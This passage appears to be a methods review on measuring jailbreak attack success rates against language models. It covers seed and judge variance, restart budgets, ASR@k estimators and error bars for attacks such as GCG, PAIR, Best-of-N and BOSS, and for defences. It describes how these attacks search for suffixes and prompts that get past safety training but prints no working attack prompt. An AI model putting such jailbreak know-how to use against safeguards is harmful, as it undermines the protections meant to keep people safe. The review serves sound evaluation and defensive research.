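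A generator may also have no sampling seed. AmpleGCG-Plus, the strongest competitor in the comparison, chose its 100 suffixes by group beam search, which keeps highly probable sequences and makes no random draws. Rerunning the trained generator with a different seed would therefore give the same suffixes. Its 99% success rate on Llama-2-13B can still vary with the training seed or with randomness in the target and the judge.

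### Five seeds and repeated verdicts

Monteuuis and colleagues studied several sources of chance together. They ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo with five seeds each on requests from JailbreakBench. The targets were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma-3-1B and Granite-4.0-1B. The judges were the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text. The results cover 11 combinations of attack, target and judge.

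Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), requires k harmful verdicts in a row. If rⱼ is 1 when verdict j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, then

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

A single "safe" verdict makes the product zero. The success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, which is the ordinary ASR when k = 1. If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability p, a prompt has a CAS of 1 with probability pᵏ. At k = 10, this probability is about 90% when p = 0.99 but only about 35% when p = 0.9.

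Mehrotra and colleagues used the opposite rule when they tested whether prompts transferred to other models. They ran their judge ten times and counted a success if any verdict was positive. A borderline response with a 50% chance of a positive verdict on each run would pass their test 99.9% of the time and the CAS test 0.1% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues used the rule during the search to decide when the attack should accept a prompt and stop, and again during the evaluation to decide whether an accepted prompt counted as a success.

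| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Verdicts required in the evaluation, from 1 to 10 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge temperature in the evaluation, from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Target temperature in the evaluation, from 0 to 1 | Moves by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Verdicts required in the search, from 1 to 10 | Rises by 12 to 30 points |
| Judge temperature in the search, from 0 to 1 | Moves by up to 8 points, or 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |
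| Target temperature in the search, from 0 to 1 | Moves by up to 14 points, or 18 for the largest target |
| Attack seed | Moves by up to 20 points for most configurations, 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

The judge's temperature in the evaluation had the largest effect. When all ten verdicts had to be harmful, Crescendo's success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of one. A fairly small amount of noise is enough to cause this drop. If every response that passed at temperature zero had a 91% chance of a harmful verdict each time it was judged at temperature one, the success rate would fall by about this much, because 0.91 to the tenth power is about 0.39. The paper's introduction describes the 54-point difference as an inflation of the ordinary ASR, but the detailed results show a fall under the ten-verdict rule.

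The ten-verdict rule made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero, so the ten verdicts probably all concerned the same response. The target model's standard temperature was 0.5, and if it had written a new response for each verdict, some prompts would almost certainly have produced both harmful and safe responses. Monteuuis and colleagues began by observing that a stored jailbreak prompt may work on only five of ten tries, but this part of their experiment seems to have measured the judge's consistency. Measuring a prompt's reliability requires a new response from the target for each verdict.

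Requiring ten verdicts during the search makes the search longer, because the attack rejects prompts it would otherwise have accepted and continues, for up to 10,000 attempts per request with Best-of-N. Some of the 12 to 30 point gain in success rate may therefore come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison would hold the number of attempts constant or report how many each version used.

### Whether a ranking needs several seeds

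Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging results over at least three seeds when reporting an absolute success rate. They consider it unnecessary to report the seed when ranking attacks, because the order of their configurations stayed the same across seeds, with PAIR first, followed by TAP and Best-of-N.

The evidence for the second recommendation is weak, because with only ten requests, a 20-point spread means the outcome changed on just two. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample may also explain some of the 50-point spread for Best-of-N. However, an appendix bases the confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 outcomes. That can't describe a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests. Ten requests and five seeds give 50 outcomes, so PAIR's reported rates of 96% and 80% would be 48 and 40 successes. For a rate of 80%, the 95% interval would run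 from 79% to 81% with 5,000 outcomes but from 67% to 89% with 50. Even the wider interval is too narrow for a claim about requests in general, since the five seeds reuse the same ten requests.

With only ten requests, it is easy to rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack succeeds on each request with a probability of 80% and another with 70%, independently. In a comparison with one seed, the weaker attack would come out ahead 22% of the time, and the two would tie 18% of the time. These figures assume that all requests are equally hard. The results vary less if the attacks almost always succeed on some requests and almost never on others.

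Monteuuis and colleagues also report that PAIR and TAP were less sensitive to the seed than Best-of-N. This may partly be the same ceiling effect as in the SALSA test, since PAIR's success rate with one verdict was already 96%. An attack that succeeds on nearly every request will look stable whatever its design. All of their targets, they note, were open-weight models with relatively limited safety training, so the same attacks could vary more on models that refuse more reliably.

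The GCG experiments described earlier show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the seed. SlotGCG beat GCG with all five seeds, but in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison of separate and joint suffix optimisation, the winner on Llama-3.1-8B changed with the seed. A ranking from one seed is reliable only when the gap between the attacks is much larger than the variation between seeds, and an evaluator has to run several seeds to know whether it is.

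## Choosing what to estimate and fixing the restart budget

An evaluator who has run an attack with several seeds can combine the outcomes into one percentage in at least four ways, and papers call all of the results an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Recruiting more patients would not fix that comparison, because the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to define the quantity they want before estimating it. The definition has to cover what counts as a success, which requests the result should apply to, and what the attacker may do and what resources it may use.

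### Four numbers called ASR

The outcomes form a grid with one row per request and one column per seed, where each cell records whether the attack succeeded on that request with that seed. The table below shows four ways to summarise the grid. Its last column gives the expected values for an invented attack on 100 requests with ten seeds. The attack has a 50% chance of success per run on 40 of the requests and a 1% chance on the other 60.

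| Number | Calculation | Question it answers | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over seeds | Share of all cells that are successes | How often does one run succeed? | 20.6% |
| Best single seed | Success rate of the best column | How well did the luckiest run do? | about 26% |
| Any of k restarts | Share of rows with at least one success | How many requests does an attacker break with k restarts? | 45.7% |
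| Every run | Share of rows with no failure | How many requests fall whatever the seed? | 0.04% |

All four values describe the same ten runs. With more seeds, the mean becomes more stable, the share of requests broken in at least one run rises, and the share broken in every run falls. The best single seed's score rises slowly and also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 requests in the same proportions, the best of ten seeds would reach only about 22%, because chance differences between seeds average out over more requests. A high best-seed figure may therefore be partly due to a small benchmark.

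The best seed's success rate is worth reporting when each run produces a universal suffix, because an attacker can run the search several times, keep the best suffix and use it on every request. But the evaluator should pick the suffix on one set of requests and measure it on another, since a suffix that scores best on the first set may have done so partly by luck. Chouldechova and colleagues list the same-set and separate-set measurements as different quantities. When the attack searches separately for each request, an attacker would have no reason to keep only the best seed's results. After ten runs they would keep the successes from all ten, so the matching quantity is the share of requests broken in at least one run.

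Given the totals from Jeong and colleagues' five GCG seeds, the share broken in at least one run could be anywhere from 68% to 100%, and the share broken in every run anywhere from 0% to 44%.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose similar summaries for variants of an attack. Their "union coverage" is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks, and they recommend it to defenders who are deciding what to patch first. They also measure how unrepresentative the best result is:

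variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The same formula works for seeds. Those five GCG seeds had a mean of 54% and a best of 68%, so the formula gives 0.2. If a paper reported only the best seed, a fifth of its headline figure would come from the choice of seed.

Labels don't reliably distinguish these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one large comparison of attacks uses "Top-1" for a success rate in which each request may have its own successful prompt, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the success rate of the single best template. A reader has to find out whether the researchers took the maximum within each request or across whole runs.

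### From one request to a test set

Let p be the per-request success probability, the chance that one fresh try succeeds on a particular request. A try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Restarts that use fresh seeds and unchanged settings meet both conditions, but successive prompts in a PAIR stream do not, because each one builds on those before it.

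For n requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, ASR@k is the average of this expression over the requests:

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Putting the average success rate into the formula for a single request gives the wrong ASR@10. For the invented attack, ASR@1 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 20.6%. After ten restarts, the chance of success is 99.9% on an easy request and 9.6% on a hard one, so ASR@10 is 0.4 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0.096 = 45.7%. Putting 20.6% into the single-request formula instead gives 1 − 0.794¹⁰ = 90.0%.

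| Restarts | Average over requests (correct) | Formula applied to the mean (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 78.0% | 100.0% |

The shortcut treats every request as moderately hard, even when some are easy and others are very hard. After five restarts, the attack has broken nearly all the easy requests, and almost all later successes come from requests it breaks once in a hundred tries. The shortcut never underestimates the success rate, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises steeply at small p and flattens at large p, and it is correct only if all requests are equally hard.

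In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% with one response to 66% with five, which fits this pattern. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses would have given 85%. The test had only 50 requests, so some of the difference could be chance.

Two attacks, or two settings of the same model, can also have the same ASR@1 but very different success rates at larger budgets. An attack that always succeeds on 20% of requests and never on the others has an ASR@49 of 20%, while one with a 20% chance on each attempt at any request has an ASR@49 of almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and 13B without an attack. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures,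 while ASR@49 rose with temperature.

The spread of the probabilities changed in a way the average didn't show. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others rose from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 responses were enough to make at least one success likely for those requests. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation had concluded that certain decoding settings make models more vulnerable, but Chouldechova and colleagues found little sign of this for a single response.

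### Estimating ASR@k from stored tries

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate ASR@k from recorded outcomes. For a request with s successes in M stored tries, the estimate for any k up to M is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k tries that contain only failures. If fewer than k tries failed, every set contains a success and the estimate is 1. Averaging the estimates over requests gives ASR@k.

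If two of ten independent runs on a request succeed, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only failures. The estimated chance of success within five restarts is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. This estimator is correct on average because any five of the runs form a valid five-restart experiment, and it averages over all such sets. Putting the observed rate of 2/10 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with k = 5 gives only 67.2%, and this method is too low on average. The formula is concave in p, so its result is too low on average when p is a noisy estimate for one request, and too high when p is an average over requests.

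*Depth, Not Breadth* uses the estimator with 100 attempts per request. It also reports the expected position of the first success when the stored attempts are put in random order. For s successes in M attempts, this is (M + 1)/(s + 1), or about 3.7 for two successes in ten attempts.

The estimator needs M to be fixed in advance, so it gives biased results for the many attacks that stop at the first success. If such an attack has a 50% chance per try, the number of tries T varies, and the estimator returns 1/T for k = 1, which averages 69% rather than 50%. For these attacks, the evaluator should instead use the share of requests that succeeded by try k, which is correct on average but noisier. The estimator also returns zero for every k up to M when a request has no successes, even though an attack with a 5% chance per try would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time.

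Each try must also be a new chance to succeed. Otherwise, the formula still holds for the stored tries but doesn't describe an attacker. In the faulty pipeline from *Depth, Not Breadth*, all 100 tries on a request were the same try repeated. Apart from numerical noise, such a request has either no successes or 100, so the estimator returns the same value for every k. The resulting flat curve would make it look as if more tries don't help, even though the pipeline never made a second, different try.

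The researchers fixed the experiment by setting the target's temperature to 1.0 for both attacks and rerunning everything. As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median over requests and dividing by the number of attempts. After the fix, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. A low ratio may indicate a problem, but it can also occur when a filter blocks every prompt and returns the same refusal each time. For GCG restarts with greedy decoding, counting distinct final suffixes makes more sense, since different suffixes can lead to the same refusal.

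### How the budget can reverse a ranking

The ASR@k curves of two attacks can cross because ASR@k depends on how success is spread over requests. An attack that always succeeds on 30% of requests and never on the others has an ASR of 30% at any budget. An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each try at every request has an ASR of 10% with one try, 27% with three and 34% with four. Which attack scores higher therefore depends on how many tries the evaluator allows.

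Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a crossing on GPT-4.1-mini when they compared Best-of-N, which randomly alters the text of a request, with another attack, ADV-LLM, on requests from the HarmBench test set. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Someone who saw only the single-attempt results would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the greater threat from an attacker who can automate queries. Feng and colleagues model the spread of per-request success probabilities with a Beta distribution, which explains why some curves climb faster than others.

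A large budget can also hide a difference between attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared random character changes with an attack that disguises the request as a code-completion task. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, single attempts succeeded 11% of the time with character changes and 50% with the code disguise, so an attacker limited to one or two queries would see a large difference. Within 100 attempts, character changes broke 89% of requests and the code disguise broke 95%.

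Rankings of defences can change too. On Gemma-2-9B, *Depth, Not Breadth* compared SAGE, which instructs the target to assess a request before answering, with a separate classifier that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, at least one attempt had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and on 10 against the classifier. If every attempt that got through was a success, SAGE let through about 20 attempts across its 12 requests, and the classifier let through about 440 across its 10. A difference of two requests is too small to show that the classifier is better, but SAGE's large per-attempt advantage had disappeared after 100 attempts per request.

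When Nguyen and colleagues changed the budget on Vicuna-7B, rewriting went from 32 points ahead of DeepInception to 50 points behind, but the number of starting points changed too. Running rewriting both as five streams of one round and as one stream of five rounds would show how much the arrangement matters when the number of responses stays at five.

The same problem affects comparisons between target models. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the robustness ranking of models changes when the evaluator samples many responses to each prompt instead of taking one greedy response.

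### Longer runs or more restarts

With a fixed amount of computation, an evaluator can run one long search or several short ones. For example, a 500-step GCG run might succeed on a request 40% of the time, and a 250-step run 25% of the time. Two independent short runs also use 500 steps, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75² = 43.8%, so restarting is slightly better. The two options would break even if the short run succeeded 22.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.775² is about 40%.

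If a short run breaks 25% of a test set on average and the requests differ in difficulty, two short runs together break between 25% and 43.8% of the requests. At the lower end, both runs break the same easy quarter of the test set, so the restart adds nothing and the single long run breaks 15 percentage points more. The evaluator therefore needs outcomes for each request, because the two averages alone cannot determine which option breaks more requests.

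Collecting these outcomes takes little extra compute. The GCG step doesn't depend on how many steps are planned, so the first half of a 500-step run is a complete 250-step run. An evaluator can save the suffix at step 250, let the search continue, and judge both suffixes afterwards. Four seeds then give four tries at each length, and the estimator above can compare two restarts of 250 steps with one run of 500. Early stopping has to be off, or searches that succeed early will end before step 500.

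Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested a more elaborate division of the budget. Their method, BOSS, starts with ten GCG runs of 30 steps each. It continues four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, which brings the total to 500 steps, and then picks one final suffix from all 14. Ordinary GCG uses all 500 steps on a single run. Both methods use 20 training requests to produce a universal suffix, which the researchers tested on 200 other requests.

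On Llama-2-7B, the model used for the search, the mean success rate over three seeds rose from 43.7% for GCG to 78.7% for BOSS. Two later variants of GCG also improved, from 29.8% to 66.8% and from 64.3% to 82.7%. This is good evidence that a single long run can be a poor use of 500 steps. But BOSS also selects suffixes differently. GCG uses the average loss over the training requests, while BOSS also uses the number of requests with a low loss and the loss on the hardest half.

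| How the program selects suffixes | GCG on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG, one run of 500 steps | 43.7% |
| New rule for which runs to continue, average loss for the final suffix | 55.0% |
| Average loss for which runs to continue, new rule for the final suffix | 65.2% |
| New rule for both | 78.7% |

Changing only the rule for choosing the final suffix raises the result from 55.0% to 78.7%, about two thirds of the total gain. No version combined the short runs with average loss for both choices, so the effect of restarting alone is unknown. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. On seven other models, several runs generally gave better results than one. The success rate often peaked at around ten runs, but it did not rise steadily with the number of runs. With too many initial runs, few steps remain for continuing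 the promising ones.

Their standard deviations should be read with caution. One partial version has a standard deviation of 30.9 points on Qwen2-7B but only 0.6 for the average over seven models. Both figures can't be right, because the standard deviations on the other six models are too small. A second set of results used a different model for the search, and its standard deviations are placeholders, according to the caption.

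BOSS also differs from restarts as ASR@k counts them. It uses the training requests to choose the best of 14 suffixes, discards the others, and tests the chosen one on new requests. A request counts as broken only if that suffix works. ASR@k would count a success from any of the 14, which would give a higher rate but measure something different.

An evaluator can also use computation to sample more responses to a finished prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* estimates that one optimisation step can take up to 100 times as much computation as sampling one more 256-token response. When the attack sampled its responses after the search, drawing 100 to 200 per prompt took the least computation to match the harm achieved by the ordinary attack, as little as a hundredth of the ordinary attack's total. An evaluator who uses the whole computation budget on steps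 and restarts and then takes a single greedy response may therefore underestimate what an attack can achieve with that budget.

### Fixing the budget before the results are known

If the curves cross, a researcher who has already seen them can choose the budget at which the preferred method wins. With the two invented attacks above, one paper could report ASR@1 and another ASR@10, and they would reach opposite conclusions from correct numbers. Deciding when to stop adding restarts after seeing the results has a similar effect. Under the any-success rule, an extra restart can raise the ASR but never lower it, so a researcher can keep going to make a defence look weak or stop early to make it look strong.

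The evaluator should therefore write down the main value of k, the settings of each run, the stopping rule and the judge before starting. They can stop working on a request once a try succeeds, as long as every failed request gets all k tries. Running a larger number of tries, M, on every request makes the estimate less noisy, and plotting the success rate from one try to M lets readers look up other budgets. The success rate at the chosen k remains the headline result, and the evaluator should label any comparison suggested by the curve as exploratory.

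Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. Fixing the success rate means comparing the budget each attack needs to break, say, half of the requests. If the attacks match on neither, a comparison usually means little unless one attack is at least as good in every respect. Beyer and colleagues also list several units that researchers have used for the budget, each of which favours different attacks.

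| Unit | Where it is useful | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | A hosted model whose provider can limit or notice queries | Work on the attacker's own machines |
| Money | Commercial models | Price changes |
| Arithmetic operations | Models the attacker can run | How many queries the provider would see |
| Processor time or elapsed time | Attacks run on the same hardware | Differences in hardware and efficiency of code |

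Search steps and restarts are convenient units for comparing versions of one attack, but poor ones for comparing different attacks. Even within GCG, a step with 512 candidates takes about four times as much compute as one with 128. BOSS and ordinary GCG used the same number of steps, yet Xiao and colleagues measured 195 minutes for BOSS and 471 for GCG. They attribute the difference to the staged search, but the same number of steps should take about the same time on the same machine if each step requires the same compute.

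Queries per success can also mislead if researchers average over successful requests only. An attack that breaks one easy request on the first query and fails on the other 99 would then average one query per success, the best possible score. Researchers should therefore report the success rate and the number of queries used on failed requests alongside the average.

The choice of unit can change which attack gets more restarts. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a PAIR run with 60 prompts and 60 responses of 500 tokens each takes 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge. A default GCG run takes 256,000. Matching the attacks on forward passes therefore gives PAIR about four runs for each GCG run, while matching them on judged responses gives GCG 60 runs for each PAIR run. Forward passes are a rough unit, because the models may differ in size and a pass over a whole prompt takes more compute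 than a pass that adds one token.

The budget should be measured in the resource that is scarce for the attacker under study. For someone attacking a hosted chatbot, that is probably queries or money, and for someone with a copy of an open-weight model, it is computation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording other resource use separately, including calls to the attacker model and the judge, gradient computations, failed calls and retries.

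A complete budget for GCG on an open-weight model could specify 500 steps with 512 candidates each, ten restarts per request with new seeds, one greedy response to each final suffix, and a success if the judge accepts any of the ten responses. Another evaluator could convert this into 2.56 million forward passes and 5,000 backward passes per request, and give a competing attack the same computation.

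## Deciding how many seeds to run and computing error bars

A second evaluator who follows the same plan, with the same success rule and budget, will get a somewhat different ASR because the seeds, and perhaps the requests, are new. Error bars show how large such differences are likely to be. Their correct width depends on whether the result should hold only for the requests in the test set or also for similar ones. It also depends on whether a seed can make the attack stronger or weaker on all requests at once.

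### Three parts of the variance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The variance of a score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from chance in the answers. These two parts are enough when chance acts on each question separately, but a random choice that affects many questions adds a third. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) includes this third part in a model for tables with two crossed factors, such as customers and the films they rate.

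For an attack, the two factors are n requests and S seeds. If every request gets one run with every seed, the mean ASR over the whole grid has the variance

Var(mean ASR) = V_seed / S + V_request / n + V_chance / (nS)

- V_seed is the shared seed effect. Some seeds may give a stronger attack on all requests, and V_seed is the variance of the success rates that different seeds would reach on an unlimited supply of similar requests. Only more seeds reduce this term.
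- V_request is the variance of the per-request success probabilities. Only more requests reduce this term.
- V_chance is the run-to-run chance that remains, when a request falls with one seed and survives another for no reason that applies to other requests. More seeds and more requests both reduce it.

In the invented attack with 40 easy and 60 hard requests, the runs are independent, so V_seed is zero. A run with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so V_chance is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.0099 = 0.106. The success probabilities differ from their mean of 0.206 with a variance V_request of 0.058. For 100 requests, this gives the following standard deviations of the mean ASR, in percentage points:

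| Seeds | New seeds, same 100 requests | New seeds and new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 |

The middle column applies when only these requests matter, for example when a developer checks a fixed list of prohibited requests before each release. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Most papers make a broader claim about how well a model resists harmful requests, so the right-hand column applies to them. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard deviation in that column is 2.4 points, because a different set of 100 requests might be easier or harder.

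### Seeds that affect every request

If one seed of a universal search produces a weak suffix, the ASR is low on 100 requests and would be about as low on 10,000. If the true success rates of suffixes from different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points, a result from one seed has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of at least 10 points, however large the test set. Averaging over five seeds reduces the error from seed variation to 4.5 points, and averaging over 25 reduces it to 2. The same applies to a trained attacker model, except that S is the number of separately trained models. Sampling more prompts from one model doesn't reduce the error from variation between models.

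Such an effect can be large. The suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged 11% success on Gemma2-2B, but the strongest reached 20% to 60%. With 741 requests, the choice of requests and independent chance together contribute less than 2 points to the standard error for any one suffix, so nearly all of this variation comes from differences between suffixes. Some of it comes from the request each suffix was optimised on, because the suffixes differed in that as well as in seed.

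When GCG runs a separate search for each request, the seed should have little or no shared effect across requests, but results from Jeong and colleagues leave some doubt. Their five GCG success rates on 50 requests, one per seed, had a standard deviation of 10.3 points around a mean of 54%. If requests succeeded or failed independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50), or 7.0 points, and less if some requests were harder than others. Even if it were 7.0 points, five seeds would show a standard deviation of 10.3 or more about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared effect, but such an effect has plausible causes. If the program resets the random number generator to the same seed before each request, every search uses the same sequence of random draws. A change in the judge or the hardware between runs would also affect all requests in a run. Evaluators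 can avoid the first cause by deriving a different seed for each request from one master seed.

The full grid of outcomes provides a better test than the totals. For each request, the evaluator computes the variance of its outcomes across seeds, then averages these variances over requests and divides by n. If seeds act separately on each request, the result should match the variance of the S success rates. If the success rates vary much more than that, the seed probably has a shared effect across requests.

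When there is no shared effect, the request-level calculation is also far more precise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and estimated the run-to-run variance in two ways. The typical error was about 70% of the true variance when the estimate used the five run totals, and about 3% when it used the individual outcomes. Wang warns that the more precise method is valid for seeds that act independently on each question, but not for training seeds.

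### Choosing the number of seeds

Miller recommends repeating each question until the chance term is small compared with the variance between questions. In the two-group example, V_chance / S falls from 0.106 with one seed to 0.021 with five and 0.011 with ten, while V_request stays at 0.058. Compared with one seed, five seeds remove about half of the total variance, and unlimited seeds would remove 65%. There is therefore little reason to go far beyond five or ten.

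If more requests are available, adding them is usually better than adding seeds. With 500 runs, one run on each of 500 requests gives a standard error of 1.8 points for requests in general, while five runs on each of 100 requests give 2.8. But this holds only if there is no seed effect shared across requests, which can't be detected with a single seed. JailbreakBench also has only 100 requests, and the effect of restarts can't be measured with one run per request. For an attack that searches separately for each request, a reasonable plan is therefore to use the whole test set and about five seeds. For universal suffixes and trained attacker models, the number of seeds matters more than the number of requests, and ten is a better minimum.

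A few seeds can give a usable mean but a poor estimate of the spread. If the success rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value with five seeds, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. With three seeds, the minimum that Monteuuis and colleagues advise, it runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times, so three similar results are weak evidence that an attack is stable.

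When only the totals are available, the interval for the mean should allow for this uncertainty by extending 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean for five seeds and 4.30 for three, instead of the usual 1.96. For the five GCG results from Jeong and colleagues, the interval for the mean success rate on the same 50 requests is 42% to 67%.

Miller advises against lowering the target model's temperature to reduce variance, unless the lower temperature is what evaluators want to study. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average chance variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The chance variance disappears, but the variance between questions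 rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. Greedy decoding can have the same effect in a jailbreak evaluation when it makes requests that sometimes succeed either always succeed or always fail.

### Error bars for one run and for several

For a typical evaluation with one run per request, Beyer and colleagues report that 75 successes in 150 requests give an ASR of 50%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They say the real uncertainty is probably larger, because sampled responses and a shift in the kind of prompts add noise.

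The second reason is correct, but the interval already includes independent chance in the responses. It uses the variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average success rate. For a single run, this variance covers both the differences between requests and the run-to-run chance. In the two-group example, 0.206 × 0.794 = 0.164, which is the sum of 0.058 and 0.106. The interval omits the shared seed effect because all 150 outcomes come from the same seed. If that effect had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct interval would be about 29% to 71%.

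With several seeds, Miller averages the outcomes for each question, takes the standard deviation of these averages over the questions and divides it by √n. The same method works for ASR@k if each request's score is its estimated chance of success within k tries. A common mistake is to treat every cell of the grid as a separate observation. The two-group example with five seeds has 500 outcomes, and the formula for 500 independent observations gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 2.8. This is too small because the five runs on each request share that request's difficulty, so they aren't independent.

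The requests may not be independent either. Beyer and colleagues note that one collection, HarmfulQA, includes 20 prompts with the same sentence pattern. If 100 requests were 50 pairs that always succeed or fail together, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be 1.4 times the value from the usual formula. Miller corrects for this by adding the products of the scores' deviations from the mean, within each group of related questions, to the variance estimate. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

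When there may be a shared seed effect, the evaluator can estimate the standard error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws artificial data sets from the observed one. Owen draws from both factors:

1. Draw n requests from the test set at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw S seeds from those used in the same way.
3. Collect the outcomes for the drawn requests and seeds, and compute the ASR.
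4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting ASRs is the estimated standard error.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count the repeats. If the draw includes a request twice and a seed three times, the outcome for that pair counts six times.

Owen notes, citing an earlier proof, that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such a grid. In the two-group example with five seeds, the correct standard error is 2.8 points. The table shows the standard error that three versions of the bootstrap would give on average.

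| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error | Shared seed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 500 outcomes separately | 1.8 points | Almost entirely missed |
| Requests, each with all its outcomes | 2.8 points | Missed |
| Requests and seeds | 3.3 points | Four fifths of its variance included |

Resampling both requests and seeds overstates the standard error here because it counts the run-to-run chance more than once. It also understates a shared seed effect when there are few seeds. Owen's exact formula implies that, with S seeds, the method captures (S − 1)/S of the variance from that effect, which is half with two seeds and none with one. So resampling only requests is best when the seeds clearly act separately on each request, and resampling both is safer for universal suffixes. With fewer than about five seeds, neither version replaces showing every seed's result.

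### Comparing two attacks

When two attacks run on the same requests, the evaluator should compare them request by request. Both attacks usually find the same requests easy, so an unusually easy test set raises both success rates and has much less effect on the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is larger the more the attacks agree on which requests are easy.

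Suppose a second attack scores 5 points higher than the two-group attack on the same 100 requests and has the same run-to-run variance. With one seed each, the standard error of the difference for these requests is √2 × 3.3 = 4.6 points, about as large as the difference. With four seeds each, it is 2.3 points. The last column below gives the probability that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference.

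| Seeds per attack | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 58% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 82% |

With one seed each, the two attacks would have different outcomes on about 21 requests. A 5-point lead could mean that the higher-scoring attack alone succeeded on 13 of them and the other alone on 8. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time.

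For a claim about requests in general, the standard error must also account for how much the lead varies from request to request. If the 5-point lead comes from an equal improvement on each of the 40 easy requests, the standard error with four seeds per attack is 2.4 points, hardly more than before. If the requests that are easy for one attack are unrelated to those that are easy for the other, it is 4.1 points, and testing both attacks on the same requests is no more precise than testing each on its own set. The evaluator can compute the standard error by taking the difference between the attacks' average outcomes on each request and applying Miller's method to these differences. A bootstrap should use the same resampled requests for both attacks but resample each attack's seeds separately, because seed 3 of one attack has no connection with seed 3 of the other.

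Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison of two models can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because, across the coding and mathematics tests in the study, the chance variance in paired comparisons was typically larger than the variance between questions. Wang has no data on jailbreaks, where the relative sizes of these variances may be different.

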